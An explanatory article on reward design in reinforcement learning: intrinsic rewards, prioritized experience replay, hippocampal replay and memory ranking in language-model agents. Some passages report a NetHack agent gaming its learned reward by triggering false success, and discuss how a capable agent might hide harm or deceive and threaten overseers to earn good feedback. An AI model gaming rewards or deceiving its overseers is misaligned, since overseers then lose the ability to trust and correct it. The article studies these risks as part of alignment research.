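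A language model can also evaluate the agent's situation directly instead of writing code. *GoalLadder* (2025) uses a model that processes images to identify states closer to the goal, then rewards the agent for approaching them. It uses distances between images to extend these evaluations to states the model never assessed. Across seven control tasks, it averaged about 95 per cent success, compared with about 45 per cent for the best competing method.

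Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model rate each new state from 0 to 10 for how much it helped the agent finish the DoorKey task. They added this rating to a novelty bonus and concluded that the combination significantly improved learning. Their results don't establish this, partly because they ran each condition only three times. The combination produced two moderately good runs and one failure. The novelty bonus alone produced one failure, one moderate run and one very good run, which was the best of any condition.

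A reward based on a model's judgments can also favor the wrong behavior. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained to play the game NetHack, using a reward learned from a language model's opinions about progress. The agent was supposed to reach a character called the Oracle, but it discovered that hallucinating in the game could make the environment falsely record a success.

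### Rewards grounded in consequences

Designers could check success automatically in these experiments, but that is much harder for an agent that does open-ended work for people over months or years. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose that future agents of this kind should learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measured consequences in the world instead of people's advance judgments of the agent's actions.

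No single measurement would suit every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting users influence how the measurements combine into a reward. For the ore robot, the measurements might be kilos delivered, battery charge and damage to the ground. If the mine manager complained about ruts in the road, the system would give damage more weight. Silver and Sutton hope such feedback would correct a badly chosen reward before it did serious harm.

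Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain's reward system, replies that flexibility is not enough. If a reward has 100 adjustable settings and every combination of them would produce a dangerous agent, no way of choosing among the combinations will make the agent safe. The optimal reward problem has the same limitation, because r* is only the best reward in the set 𝓡 and will be unacceptable if every reward in the set is.

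This is sound, but it matters only if every available reward is dangerous. Byrnes thinks so because nearly all proposed rewards depend on what someone or something outside the agent can observe. A penalty for stealing then works in practice as a penalty for getting caught. If the manager reduces the robot's reward whenever she notices missing ore, the robot can avoid the penalty by leaving the ore alone or by hiding the theft. A sufficiently capable agent could also get good feedback by deceiving or threatening the people who give it.

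The argument is strongest for agents that can plan around their supervisors. A robot that can't represent what the manager knows can't deliberately deceive her, and user feedback may be enough to correct its reward. For more capable agents, Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on users noticing harm in time, and an agent that benefits from hiding harm has a reason to keep them from noticing. Byrnes gives a reason to distrust a broad class of rewards but doesn't prove that all of them fail.

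Byrnes thinks human social instincts suggest a way to design a reward that serves a goal. People can feel distress about the suffering of someone far away, even if they could ignore it without anyone finding out. He infers that the brain computes some rewards from a person's thoughts as well as from outside events. A comparable reward for a machine would have to depend on what its world model represented, including harm that no one else had noticed.

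Byrnes has since called for a research field on reward function design. By his account, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He sees a similar imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from rewards much more than how it generates them. He says he has only hypotheses about the social instincts, and that the work needs much more experimental data.

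One reply proposed using simulations in which many agents have to cooperate to search for rewards that produce good behaviour. Byrnes agreed that some settings will need trial and error, since people's innate drives also vary in strength and cause trouble at either extreme. But he thinks theory has to come first, to find a set of rewards that includes at least some good ones. He also warned that a reward could pass every test in a simulation and fail outside it. For example, an AI that learned among other AIs might come to care about them and be indifferent to people.

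Another reply recommended work on goals that would make an agent accept being shut down or monitored. Byrnes answered that designing an agent's motivation is a different task from designing its reward function. A motivation can be described in words, such as "leave the humans in control", but a reward function has to be runnable code. To reward an agent for leaving people in control, the code would have to find the representations of people and control in the agent's learned, unlabeled world model.

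## Scores for novelty, learning and control

Some rewards are easy to write as code because they don't depend on any task, while a reward for leaving people in control is hard to write. A program can count how often a robot has seen something, measure how badly the robot predicted what came next, or estimate how many different outcomes the robot could cause. Designers use these scores to make agents explore when task rewards are rare or absent.

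### A noisy screen and a puzzle box

Suppose the ore robot finds two devices beside its charger. One is a screen that shows red, green, blue or white at random each time the robot looks. The robot knows the four colours are equally likely, so it has nothing to learn by watching. The other is a box with a lamp and four buttons. One button lights the lamp and the rest do nothing, but the robot doesn't know which button works.

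*Visit counts* reward novelty. A common bonus is

r = 1/√N

where N is the number of times the agent has made the same observation, including this time. If the robot looks at the screen 100 times, it sees each colour about 25 times, and another look earns about 0.2. If it presses the working button 100 times, another press earns about 0.1. The screen therefore becomes the better source of bonuses. If the screen were so detailed that no picture ever repeated, every look would earn the full bonus of 1.

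*Forecast error* measures how far the agent's prediction of its next observation was from the truth. Most writers call this prediction error too, but δ and Gershman's expected prediction error concern reward and value, not observations. For an agent that predicts with probabilities, the reward can be the surprise, −log₂ P(o). Active inference agents, by contrast, act to keep surprise low. Every look at the screen has a surprise of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The first press on the box has a surprise of 2 bits if the lamp lights and 0.42 bits if it doesn't, an average of 0.81. After the robot has found the right button, the surprise of a press is zero. Forecast error therefore ranks the screen above the box from the start, and a robot that maximises it will watch the screen for ever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

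*Learning progress* is the fall in forecast error:

r = (error before learning) − (error after learning)

Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, trace this idea to Schmidhuber's 1991 work and describe a 2007 version by Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner that compares the average error over two stretches of time. Watching the screen brings no progress, because the next colour is always as hard to predict as the last. The first press on the box brings 0.81 bits of progress on average, because the robot can then predict what that button does.

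*Information gain* measures the change in the agent's beliefs about something it doesn't know:

r = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)]

Here q(w) is the probability the agent gave to possibility *w* before the observation, and p(w) is the probability it gives afterwards. If the first button lights the lamp, the probability of one possibility rises from 1/4 to 1, a gain of 2 bits. If it doesn't, the other three each rise from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of 0.42 bits. The average is again 0.81 bits. The agreement with learning progress depends on the robot updating its beliefs perfectly. A real learner may forget or overreact, and its errors can then rise and fall without any lasting gain in knowledge.

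*Empowerment* measures control. In a state *s* it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where I is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, or how much the choice of action reveals about what will follow. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. The robot can't affect the screen, so its empowerment there is zero. At the box it can turn the lamp on or leave it off, which is worth 1 bit. Strictly, this holds even before the robot finds the right button, because empowerment depends on how the box works. A robot that estimated it from its own beliefs would get zero until it had solved the box.

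| Score | Screen, 100th look | Box, first press | Box, 100th press of the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Forecast error | 2 bits | 0.81 bits | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.81 bits | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.81 bits | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Learning progress and information gain score the box above the screen while the robot still has something to learn from the box, and then score the two equally. Empowerment keeps scoring the box higher. But if the screen came with a remote control that could select any of 16 pictures, the robot's empowerment there would be 4 bits, and the screen would rank first. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this failure "camping on a toy".

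Information gain avoids rewarding noise only if it measures changes in beliefs about lasting facts. In Belikov's example of a fair die, each throw removes all the agent's uncertainty about which face is up, a gain of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. A robot scored on its beliefs about the screen's present colour would likewise gain 2 bits from every look.

The designer can partly fix the problem with forecast error by training a second model to infer, from two successive observations, which action the agent took between them. The agent then predicts only the features that this model uses. The colour on the screen doesn't help identify the robot's actions, so the robot doesn't try to predict it. The drawback is that these features might also exclude the noon heat, which the robot can't control but needs to know about.

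### How the learner affects the score

Linke and colleagues compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a much simpler setting. At each step, an agent chose which of several numbers to sample, and a separate learner estimated the average of each. In their first problem, one number was constant, two varied at random around a fixed average, and the fourth drifted slowly. A good agent would sample all four at first, then sample the constant number less often, then the noisy ones, and spend most of its time on the drifting one.

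Each learner changed its estimate by αe, where *e* was its latest forecast error. One reward was the size of this change, α|e|. Linke and colleagues chose it because information gain also depends on how much the estimate changes. For a learner whose beliefs follow a normal distribution with fixed variance σ², the gain is proportional to the square of the change divided by 2σ².

With a fixed α, this reward led the agent to the noisy numbers, because their continual errors kept the estimates moving. The researchers then added Autostep, which lowers α when errors keep changing sign and keeps it high when they mostly have the same sign. With Autostep, the same reward led the agent to the drifting number and produced the lowest average error of any reward, 0.108, compared with 0.292 for squared forecast error.

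The learning-progress reward with two windows did worse. It produced the right behaviour in only one of twelve combinations of window settings with fixed-α learners, and in none with Autostep. The drifting number never becomes easier to predict, so a reward for falling error gives the agent little reason to keep following it.

Sorg's results showed that a designed reward can make up for a learner's weaknesses. Linke and colleagues recommend improving the learner instead. They argue that if the agent can detect that it is learning nothing from a number, it can stop adjusting its estimate, and a simple reward will then be enough. This worked in a setting with a single state, where the agent could sample any number at any time, but a robot also has to travel to the places where it might learn something. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes another learning-progress reward for larger environments,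 but still describes reliable exploration near unlearnable noise as an open problem.

### An alarm and a display

An agent that maximises its score perfectly may still not gather the best available evidence. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines this with an imaginary machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings.

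When the machine starts, the agent makes an irreversible choice between inspecting it and playing with it. If the agent inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display goes dark. If it plays, the display stays on, but it never gets the answer. Each press of a play button shows a digit that depends on the button and a colour that depends on a coin toss. The agent already knows how the display works and can observe the alarm whichever choice it makes, so playing has no advantage as a source of evidence.

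Viteri and colleagues compare policies by asking whether an agent that followed one policy could use its record to write a convincing record of another. An agent that inspected could write a convincing record of play by tossing coins for the colours, working out the digits and copying what the alarm did. An agent that played couldn't do the same for inspection, because the alarm may still ring later however long it has been silent, so the agent would have to guess what the inspection would have revealed.

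The size of the failure is

δ = min over methods of (max over worlds of d)

where a method is any rule for turning one record into the other, a world is one possible way the machine behaves, and *d* is the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and the invented records give to any event. An agent that inspects with probability *s* has an error of (1 − s)/2 in reproducing an inspection. The error is 0 if it always inspects and 1/2 if it never does, which is no better than guessing by a coin toss. Inspection *strictly dominates* play, because its records can replace those of play and the reverse is false.

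Several common scores nevertheless rank play higher:

- **Visit counts.** After inspecting, the agent sees a dark display and a mostly silent alarm, and both count as the same observation. After 64 of these, the next earns about 0.12. A player sees more variety, and an observation it has made only eight times earns about 0.33. If the agent adds up its bonuses over 64 steps or more, every policy with the highest total skips the inspection.
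- **Forecast error.** Each coin toss has a surprise of 1 bit, even though the agent knows the coin is fair. The display changes on every second step, so with γ = 0.9 the tosses alone are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7 bits. Play has the higher total for every discount factor below 1.
- **Empowerment.** A player can choose the digit, which is worth 1 bit on every second step. An agent that inspected controls nothing.

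The count and surprise scores reward variety as if it were evidence. Empowerment instead rewards control, and a player does keep some control that an inspecting agent gives up. Whether it is a mistake to score the player higher for this depends on what the display is useful for.

### When belief-based scores work

Information gain leads the agent to inspect for every discount factor below 1, as do three other rewards for changes in belief, which Viteri and colleagues call Brier, Hellinger and Absolute. The four rewards differ in a second example, where an agent doesn't know four fair bits, so there are 16 possible worlds. It can learn all four bits at once, or learn three one after another and never learn the fourth. The table gives the undiscounted totals, calculated from the formulas.

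| Reward for each change from q to p | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information, Σ p log₂(p/q) | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Brier, Σ (p − q)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger, Σ (√p − √q)² | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute, Σ \|p − q\| | 1.88 | 3.00 |

Under the last two rewards, the agent can get more reward by learning less. When it learns one bit at a time, each bit halves the number of possible worlds and moves its beliefs by an Absolute distance of 1, so three small moves add up to more reward than one large move. Information and Brier don't have this fault, because their expected totals depend only on the agent's first and final beliefs. The terms in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping.

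Viteri and colleagues prove a general result for scores of this kind. The total must be the expected rise in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs, which information and Brier both satisfy. Every strict improvement in exploration then earns a higher total, provided that

- the numbers of possible worlds, actions and observations are finite;
- the agent starts by giving every possible world some probability; and
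- the total is undiscounted.

The alarm example shows why the number of worlds matters, because the delay could be any length and so there are infinitely many worlds. Suppose the agent starts by giving "never" a probability of 1/2, the shortest delay 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. After ten silent checks, a player puts the chance that the alarm will ever ring at 1 in 1,025. Given unlimited time, it becomes almost certain of the answer, so its total information gain is 2 bits, the same as for an agent that inspected. Inspection and play therefore get the same undiscounted score. But however long the player has waited, there are worlds in which the alarm rings later, and in those worlds the player is confidently wrong. With finitely many worlds, each has at least some positive probability *a*, so an average error of ε means the error in any one world is at most ε/a.

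Discounting breaks the tie in favour of inspection because it gives more weight to earlier learning, but the same preference can make an agent learn less overall. Suppose an agent must choose between learning three bits now and four bits three steps later. With γ = 0.9, the four bits are worth 4 × 0.729, or about 2.9, so the agent takes the three.

To meet the conditions, a real robot would need a complete list of the ways its surroundings might work and exact probabilities for all of them. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement even when the number of worlds is infinite. The score is a weighted sum of the errors an agent's records make in reproducing each item on a list of possible experiences. They prove that no algorithm can compute such scores in general. In a study of 22 small sets of worlds, a simplified version did better than the Brier score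 in 18, tied in two and lost in two. An earlier benchmark produced no wins over Brier, and they don't claim that their score is better in practice.

### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

These proofs concern perfect maximisers, and practical agents are far from perfect. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards in a single agent design, Dreamer. A Dreamer agent learns a world model from its experiences and trains its policies on sequences of events simulated in that model. The intrinsic reward affected the world model only by changing which experiences the agent collected.

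The researchers sorted the rewards into three families. Nine *curiosity* rewards used prediction error, disagreement between models, or learning progress. Four *entropy* rewards were higher for states unlike those the agent had often seen. Eleven *competency* rewards, including versions of empowerment, measured how reliably the agent's choices led to distinguishable results.

Each agent learned to predict task rewards while it explored, but it didn't explore to get those rewards. The researchers then trained a separate policy on the predicted rewards, only in imagination, and tested it before it had practised the task. They compared its score with that of an agent trained on the task throughout.

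In 25 body-control tasks, where the agent received readings such as joint positions, many of the intrinsic rewards led to performance as good as that of an agent trained on the task itself after a million steps of exploration. Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools to reach further materials, was harder, and the agent saw only images. After five million steps, the best method reached 51 per cent of the task-trained agent's performance. Many entropy and competency rewards did no better than random exploration.

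Curiosity was the strongest family overall. Keller and colleagues ranked all the methods from 0 to 100 in six settings and averaged the ranks of the best four in each family, using the type of world model that suited each family best. Curiosity averaged 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. This comparison somewhat favors curiosity over entropy, because it uses the best four of nine curiosity methods but all four entropy methods. Competency ranked lowest even though it had the most methods to choose from.

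Which method leads also depends on the measure. In a different comparison, Keller and colleagues let the agents practise the task and measured their improvement over learning from scratch, averaged across nine settings. Proto-RL, an entropy method, gained 25.8 points, slightly more than the 23.8 points for Never Give Up, one of the strongest curiosity methods.

Never Give Up multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life. It did especially well in Craftax, where, after five million steps of exploration, it scored 15.8 with 500,000 steps of practice, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent starting from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up, so for a single task, training from scratch would have taken fewer steps overall. The exploration is therefore worthwhile only when it requires few resources or when the same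 model serves several tasks.

Simple forecast error was among the best rewards in Craftax before any practice, even though it also rewards noise. This doesn't contradict Viteri and colleagues, because Keller and colleagues didn't build their environments around an endless source of noise, and their agents were still learning and had only a few million steps to do so. Forecast error can be a good guide while most of what surprises an agent is still learnable.

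The poor results for competency are weak evidence against empowerment itself, because Keller and colleagues used simplified estimates of control over a single step, which they suspect work badly with images. Belikov illustrates how much a single-step estimate can miss with a device that takes two button presses and then shows whether they differed. When the agent chooses each press at random, neither press alone gives any information about the result, so the one-step score is zero. The two presses together determine the result, so the two-step score is 1 bit.

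### Knowledge, control and important goals

The case for these scores is that knowledge and control are useful for almost any goal. A robot that has mapped the terrain can use the map to find ore, shade or a charger. Keller and colleagues likewise argue that experience is valuable insofar as it supports a model that can guide later behaviour. Their results offer some evidence for this, since agents that explored without a task could often perform one afterwards.

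Viteri and colleagues' criterion compares records by how accurately one can reproduce another. If one record can reproduce a second with an error of at most ε in every possible world, then someone who uses the records to choose between options worth from 0 to 1 loses at most ε, on average, by having the first record instead of the second. This bound holds whatever the options are worth within that range, so better evidence by this criterion is at least as good for every such decision.

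The guarantee doesn't account for what the agent gives up to get the evidence. After an inspection, the display stays dark, so if the designer's most important goal is to keep showing a certain digit, the agent should play, even though it will learn less. Viteri and colleagues explicitly don't require an exploring agent to keep control of its environment. By their criterion, a robot that mapped the whole site but ended up stuck at the bottom of the gully could still be a complete explorer.

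Belikov suggests making an agent's movements less reliable as its energy runs low, which would give an agent that maximises its long-run control a reason to recharge without a separate reward for charge. For example, if a weak battery made the ore robot get the wrong result at the puzzle box 11 per cent of the time, its empowerment there would fall from 1 bit to about half a bit. Belikov proposes experiments to test whether agents learn to recharge, but hasn't reported any results.

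An agent can't use scores for novelty, learning and control to determine which knowledge matters. Suppose a robot can find out either which one of 16 stones contains a fleck of quartz or whether its main charger works. If the possibilities are equally likely in each case, checking the stones gives 4 bits and checking the charger gives 1, so information gain ranks the stones first. Suppose also that a full recharge is worth 1, that a small backup charger always works but is worth only 0.6, and that the robot has time to try only one charger. Without more information, it should use the backup and get 0.6. If it first finds out whether the main charger works, it gets 1 half the time and 0.6 otherwise, an average of 0.8. The 1 bit about the charger is therefore worth 0.2, while the 4 bits about the stones are worth nothing. This calculation requires the values of the two chargers, which a task-free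 score doesn't include.

A more careful definition of exploration doesn't remove this problem. Viteri and colleagues give an example in which an agent can read either of two unknown bits but loses the other. Their criterion ranks neither choice above the other, and their score can rank them only because someone has assigned weights to the bits. Practical agents face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In Keller and colleagues' tests in a simulated kitchen, one curiosity method succeeded with the microwave every time, but none of the 24 rewards led an agent to succeed with the hinged cabinet. The agents would have explored the same places even if the cabinet had held something essential.

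The scores also imply attitudes to risk that nobody chose. Suppose the robot has 1 bit of control at every step, so its discounted total is 10 with γ = 0.9. A tool on the far side of the gully would raise its control to 1.2 bits and the total to 12. Ignoring the time it takes to cross, the robot will go if its chance of being destroyed is below one in six, because 5/6 × 12 = 10. If the tool raised its control to 2 bits, the robot would accept any risk below one half.

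Information gain can make the robot even more reckless. Once the robot has learned everything except what lies at the bottom of the gully, it gains no information by staying out, so any chance of learning something there makes going in the better choice, however likely the fall is to destroy the robot. Al-Husaini and Rolf limited such trade-offs by ranking self-maintenance above curiosity, using priority constants they had to choose themselves.

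## Choosing which past experiences to learn from

The ore robot can also learn while it sits at the charger, by revisiting steps stored from earlier trips. Researchers call this *experience replay*. The robot takes a stored step, computes its prediction error as if the step had just happened, and adjusts its estimates. This takes computing time, but it requires no more trips and doesn't risk a fall into the gully.

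The robot rarely has time to replay every experience, so it needs a way to choose among them. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, kept its last million steps and picked among them at random, replaying each about eight times on average. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) noticed in *Prioritized Experience Replay* that, with random selection, the program discards some steps without ever replaying them.

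"Prioritized Experience Replay" uses an artificial task to show how much a bad choice of experiences can slow learning. An agent must choose the right one of two actions at each of *n* consecutive places, and any mistake ends the attempt. With ten places, random actions succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts, so the only useful memory is stored among many nearly identical failures. An agent that always replayed whichever step would most improve its estimates learned exponentially faster than one that chose at random. No practical agent can choose this way, because it would have to know the effect of each replay in advance.

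Reward is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Suppose the robot has stored three steps:

- It docked at the charger and got the usual reward of 1, which ended the trip. It had expected 1.
- It drove over loose rock in an old quarry and damaged a wheel, which ended the trip with a reward of −0.7. It had expected 0.3.
- It drove straight down from the ridge to the slope, instead of going round a boulder as usual, and got no reward. It had valued this way down at 0.5.

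With γ = 0.9 and the slope correctly valued at 0.9, the errors are 1 − 1 = 0 at the charger, −0.7 − 0.3 = −1 in the quarry and 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31 on the ridge. The agent can still learn from the painful memory of the quarry and the dull memory of the ridge, but not from the charger, its most pleasant memory.

### Replaying the biggest errors

Schaul and colleagues wanted to rank steps by expected learning progress. Since an agent can't observe this directly, they used the size of the prediction error as a proxy. Each step gets a priority

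p = |δ| + ε

where ε is a small constant that keeps a step with no error from disappearing for good. The agent then picks step *i* with probability

P(i) = pᵢᵃ / Σ pₖᵃ

The exponent *a* controls how strongly priority matters, and *a* = 0 gives random replay. With ε = 0.01 and *a* = 0.6, one of the settings used on Atari, the robot picks the quarry 64 per cent of the time, the ridge 32 per cent and the charger 4 per cent.

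If an agent always replayed the step with the largest error, it might never return to a step whose error started small, because it updates a step's error only when it replays that step. New steps enter with the highest priority for the same reason. Always choosing the largest error also makes the agent replay the same few steps repeatedly. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) adds that early value estimates are noisy, so an agent that sampled steps in direct proportion to their errors would overfit.

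Choosing by error also distorts what the agent learns when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a charger works nine times out of ten and gives a reward of 1 when it does, so its true value is 0.9. Failures produce larger errors than successes, so they make up more than a tenth of the experiences the robot replays. With *a* = 1 and a negligible ε, the estimate settles at 0.75, where the updates from failures and successes cancel out.

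To correct this, the agent shrinks the adjustment for steps that it replays too often. With *N* stored steps, it multiplies each adjustment by

wᵢ = [1 / (N × P(i))]ᵇ

and divides all the weights by the largest. With *b* = 1, the weights are 0.06 for the quarry, 0.13 for the ridge and 1 for the charger, which fully offsets the difference in how often the robot picks them. The robot still visits the quarry often but takes small steps each time, which suits neural networks, because a single large adjustment can disrupt them. Schaul and colleagues started *b* at 0.4 or 0.5 and raised it to 1 by the end of training, reasoning that bias matters little while the estimates are still changing fast.

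Prioritized replay raised DQN's median score over 49 games from 48 to 106, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player 100, and DQN improved on 41 of the games. Double DQN, a stronger program, gained less, with its median over 57 games rising from 111 to 128. Fatemi (2026) reports in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* that prioritized replay was one of the most influential parts of Rainbow, a later program that combined several improvements to DQN, but that more recent work found settings where random replay does better.

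Ranking memories by their error probably works less well when the agent can't learn to predict some of the randomness it meets. A memory of a random reward keeps producing errors however often the robot replays it, just as the noisy screen kept producing forecast errors. Schaul and colleagues also tried ranking steps by how much their error had fallen since the last replay, which did no better than ranking by error alone. They caution that their games contained little randomness, so this was hardly a fair test.

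Other agents don't use the error at all. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained model that processes images and text to pick out promising stretches of experience. Across games and robot tasks, its agents' average success rates were 15 to 57 per cent higher than those of earlier approaches.

### Gain and need

An agent may make a large error about a place it will never see again, or one where it has no better option. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that an agent should instead rank each memory by how much extra reward it can expect from replaying it. They showed that this expected extra reward is the product of two terms.

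*Gain* is how much better the agent would choose in the remembered situation after the replay:

Gain = Σ [π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)] Q_new(s, a)

Here π_old and π_new are the probabilities of taking each action before and after the replay, and Q_new is the updated estimate of each action's value. *Need* is the expected number of future visits to that situation, with later visits discounted:

Need = Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in s after t steps)

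Suppose replaying a step completely replaces the old estimate, and the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate. In the quarry, after the replay, the robot will drive round the rock, which it values at 0.2, instead of taking an action worth −0.7, so the gain is 0.9. On the ridge, going round the boulder takes an extra step and is worth 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73. The direct way turns out to be worth 0.81, so the gain is 0.08. At the charger, docking is the only sensible action, and replaying it changes nothing.

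The robot is on the ridge now and returns every six steps, so the need for the ridge is 1 + 0.53 + 0.28 + … ≈ 2.1. It passes the charger three steps after the ridge on each round. It rarely goes to the quarry, so suppose the need there is 0.05.

| Memory | Reward | Size of error | Gain | Need | Gain × need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking at the charger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Loose rock in the quarry | −0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
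| Straight down from the ridge | 0 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 2.1 | 0.17 |

Ranking by reward puts the charger memory first, ranking by error puts the quarry memory first, and ranking by gain times need puts the ridge memory first. If the mine manager planned a month of work in the quarry, the need there might rise to 2, which would raise the quarry memory's gain times need to 1.8 without changing its reward or error.

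Gain also treats good and bad surprises differently. If the charger delivered 0.6 one day instead of 1, the error would be −0.4, and prioritized replay would replay that experience often. But if there is no other charger, the robot will keep using this one, so the gain is zero.

The theory's main weakness as a design for machines is that gain depends on how the replay will change the agent's choices. To rank its memories exactly, the robot would have to try out every replay first, which is most of the work the ranking was supposed to save. Mattar and Daw presented their score as an account of which memories are worth replaying, and left open how a brain might find them without so much computation.

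### Replay in rats and people

The theory was meant to explain recordings from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each of its *place cells* fires when a rat is in a particular spot. When the rat pauses or sleeps, the cells often fire in sequence, tracing a path much faster than the rat could run it. The sequence can go forwards or backwards along the path.

Gain and need predict when replay should run backwards and when it should run forwards. After an unexpected reward, gain is largest for the step the rat has just taken. Replaying that step raises the value of the place before the reward, which gives the step leading to that place a gain too, and so on back along the path. Before a run, need is largest for the places just ahead, so the sequence runs forwards. In recordings by Diba and Buzsáki, 841 of 887 forward sequences came before a run, and 395 of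 464 backward sequences came after one.

The effects of changes in reward on replay also fit this account. Ambrose and colleagues found that rats replayed backwards more often after a larger reward than usual and less often after a smaller one, while forward replay stayed about the same. If experiences were ranked by the size of the prediction error, replay should increase after both changes. Rats also replay the path to a place where they were shocked and then don't go there, which makes sense if the replay helps them decide to stay away.

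Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, credit Mattar and Daw's theory with explaining replay in both rodents and humans, but object that it assumes an animal already knows its surroundings. They give the example of two slot machines, one known to pay out 51 per cent of the time and the other expected to pay out 50 per cent, but with great uncertainty. Mattar and Daw's definition of gain favours replaying the known machine. Replaying the uncertain machine has the larger gain if the agent also considers what it might learn and how it could use that information later. Antonov and Dayan extend the theory to include the value of this information and derive predictions for new experiments. The extended theory requires much more computation because the agent has to plan over its possible future beliefs, so they limit the planning to a few steps ahead.

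Some recordings are harder to reconcile with any theory in which replay guides choices. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, four rats ran a maze with safe arms and arms where they got shocks. Nearly all the replay happened at the main reward site between trials, and it didn't favour either kind of arm. The study is small, and gain partly predicts replay at a reward site, but the lack of preference is still hard to explain.

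Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017), in *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch*, found that replay concentrated on the rat's current path just before it set off for a reward and just after it arrived. Such replay predicted how accurately the rat would choose later. During long periods of rest, replay no longer favored the current path.

Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found a similar split in people. Before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful, which fits prioritizing replay by gain and need. After learning the result, they replayed the paths they had visited least recently. Need would usually be low for those paths, so this replay looks more like a way to keep old memories from fading. The theory might still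 explain it if forgetting makes the brain's estimates unreliable and so raises the gain from refreshing them, but the original version leaves out uncertainty.

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* proposes that replay feeds directly into a decision in progress, through fast changes in neural activity. Replay may do this instead of training stored values, or it may do both, since the fast changes could happen alongside slower learning.

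### Importance scores in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually stores its experiences as text and learns from them without changing the model. It retrieves a few records and adds them to the model's input, so the ranking of experiences determines which ones the input includes.

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a simulated town of 25 characters that worked this way. For every new record, they asked the language model to rate its likely poignancy from 1, for events like brushing teeth, to 10, for events like a break-up. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone out on a date. The score for retrieval was

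score = recency + importance + relevance

after rescaling each part to run from 0 to 1. Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by half a per cent for every hour since the agent last retrieved the record, which leaves 0.89 after a day and 0.03 after a month. Relevance measures how close the record's meaning is to that of the present situation.

The agent also used importance ratings to decide when to draw general conclusions. It did this whenever the ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, and it stored the conclusions as well. The conclusions changed some choices. When asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, a character with only raw records named the neighbour he passed most often, but with the conclusions he named someone who shared his interest in research.

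Removing any of the main components made the characters less believable, but this doesn't show whether the components help an agent succeed at a task. The model rates each record only once, when the agent stores it, and the prompt doesn't include the agent's goal. A robot with this memory might rate a slightly warm wheel bearing as no more important than brushing teeth, though the warmth could be the first sign of a breakdown. Relevance helps only if a later situation resembles the record.

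Even so, most agents that retrieve memories still use this scheme, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). The agents in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) each have an explicit goal, such as hosting an event, but they also attach a model's estimate of importance to every memory.

### Scoring memories by their results

Newer systems learn which memories help. *RoMeRL* (2026) describes the usual rule. Each memory has a usefulness score Q, and after a task with reward *r*, the agent updates every memory that it retrieved:

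Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

If α = 0.2 and the agent retrieves a memory with a score of 0.5 for a task that earns a reward of 1, the memory's score rises to 0.6. The score of every memory retrieved for that task moves towards the same reward, even if the memory didn't affect the result. The scores of memories that the agent didn't retrieve don't change, so a useful memory's low score may get few chances to rise. *RoMeRL* points out the further difficulty that every new memory adds another score to learn.

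*MemQ* (2026) first discards memories that are too unlike the current situation, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of similarity and learned value. It learns the values from prediction errors, so a memory can get credit for benefits that come later. If no memory is similar enough, the agent works without any.

The same question arises when an agent must delete memories. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) scores each memory on features such as success, age, how often the agent has used it, and how useful it has proved. One version uses fixed weights that raise the scores of successful and frequently used memories and lower those of failed, old or redundant ones. Another searches for good weights on 20 practice tasks. The fixed weights make sense when failures are mostly clutter, as in one test that adds three failed records for every real one. But they also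 lower the score of the quarry memory, the robot's only record of what loose rock does to its wheels.

### Selecting practice for reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models on large sets of problems, but the models learn nothing from many of them. In GRPO, a common training method, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt changes the model in proportion to its reward minus *p*, the share of attempts that were correct. When every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, this difference is always zero, so the problem doesn't change the model.

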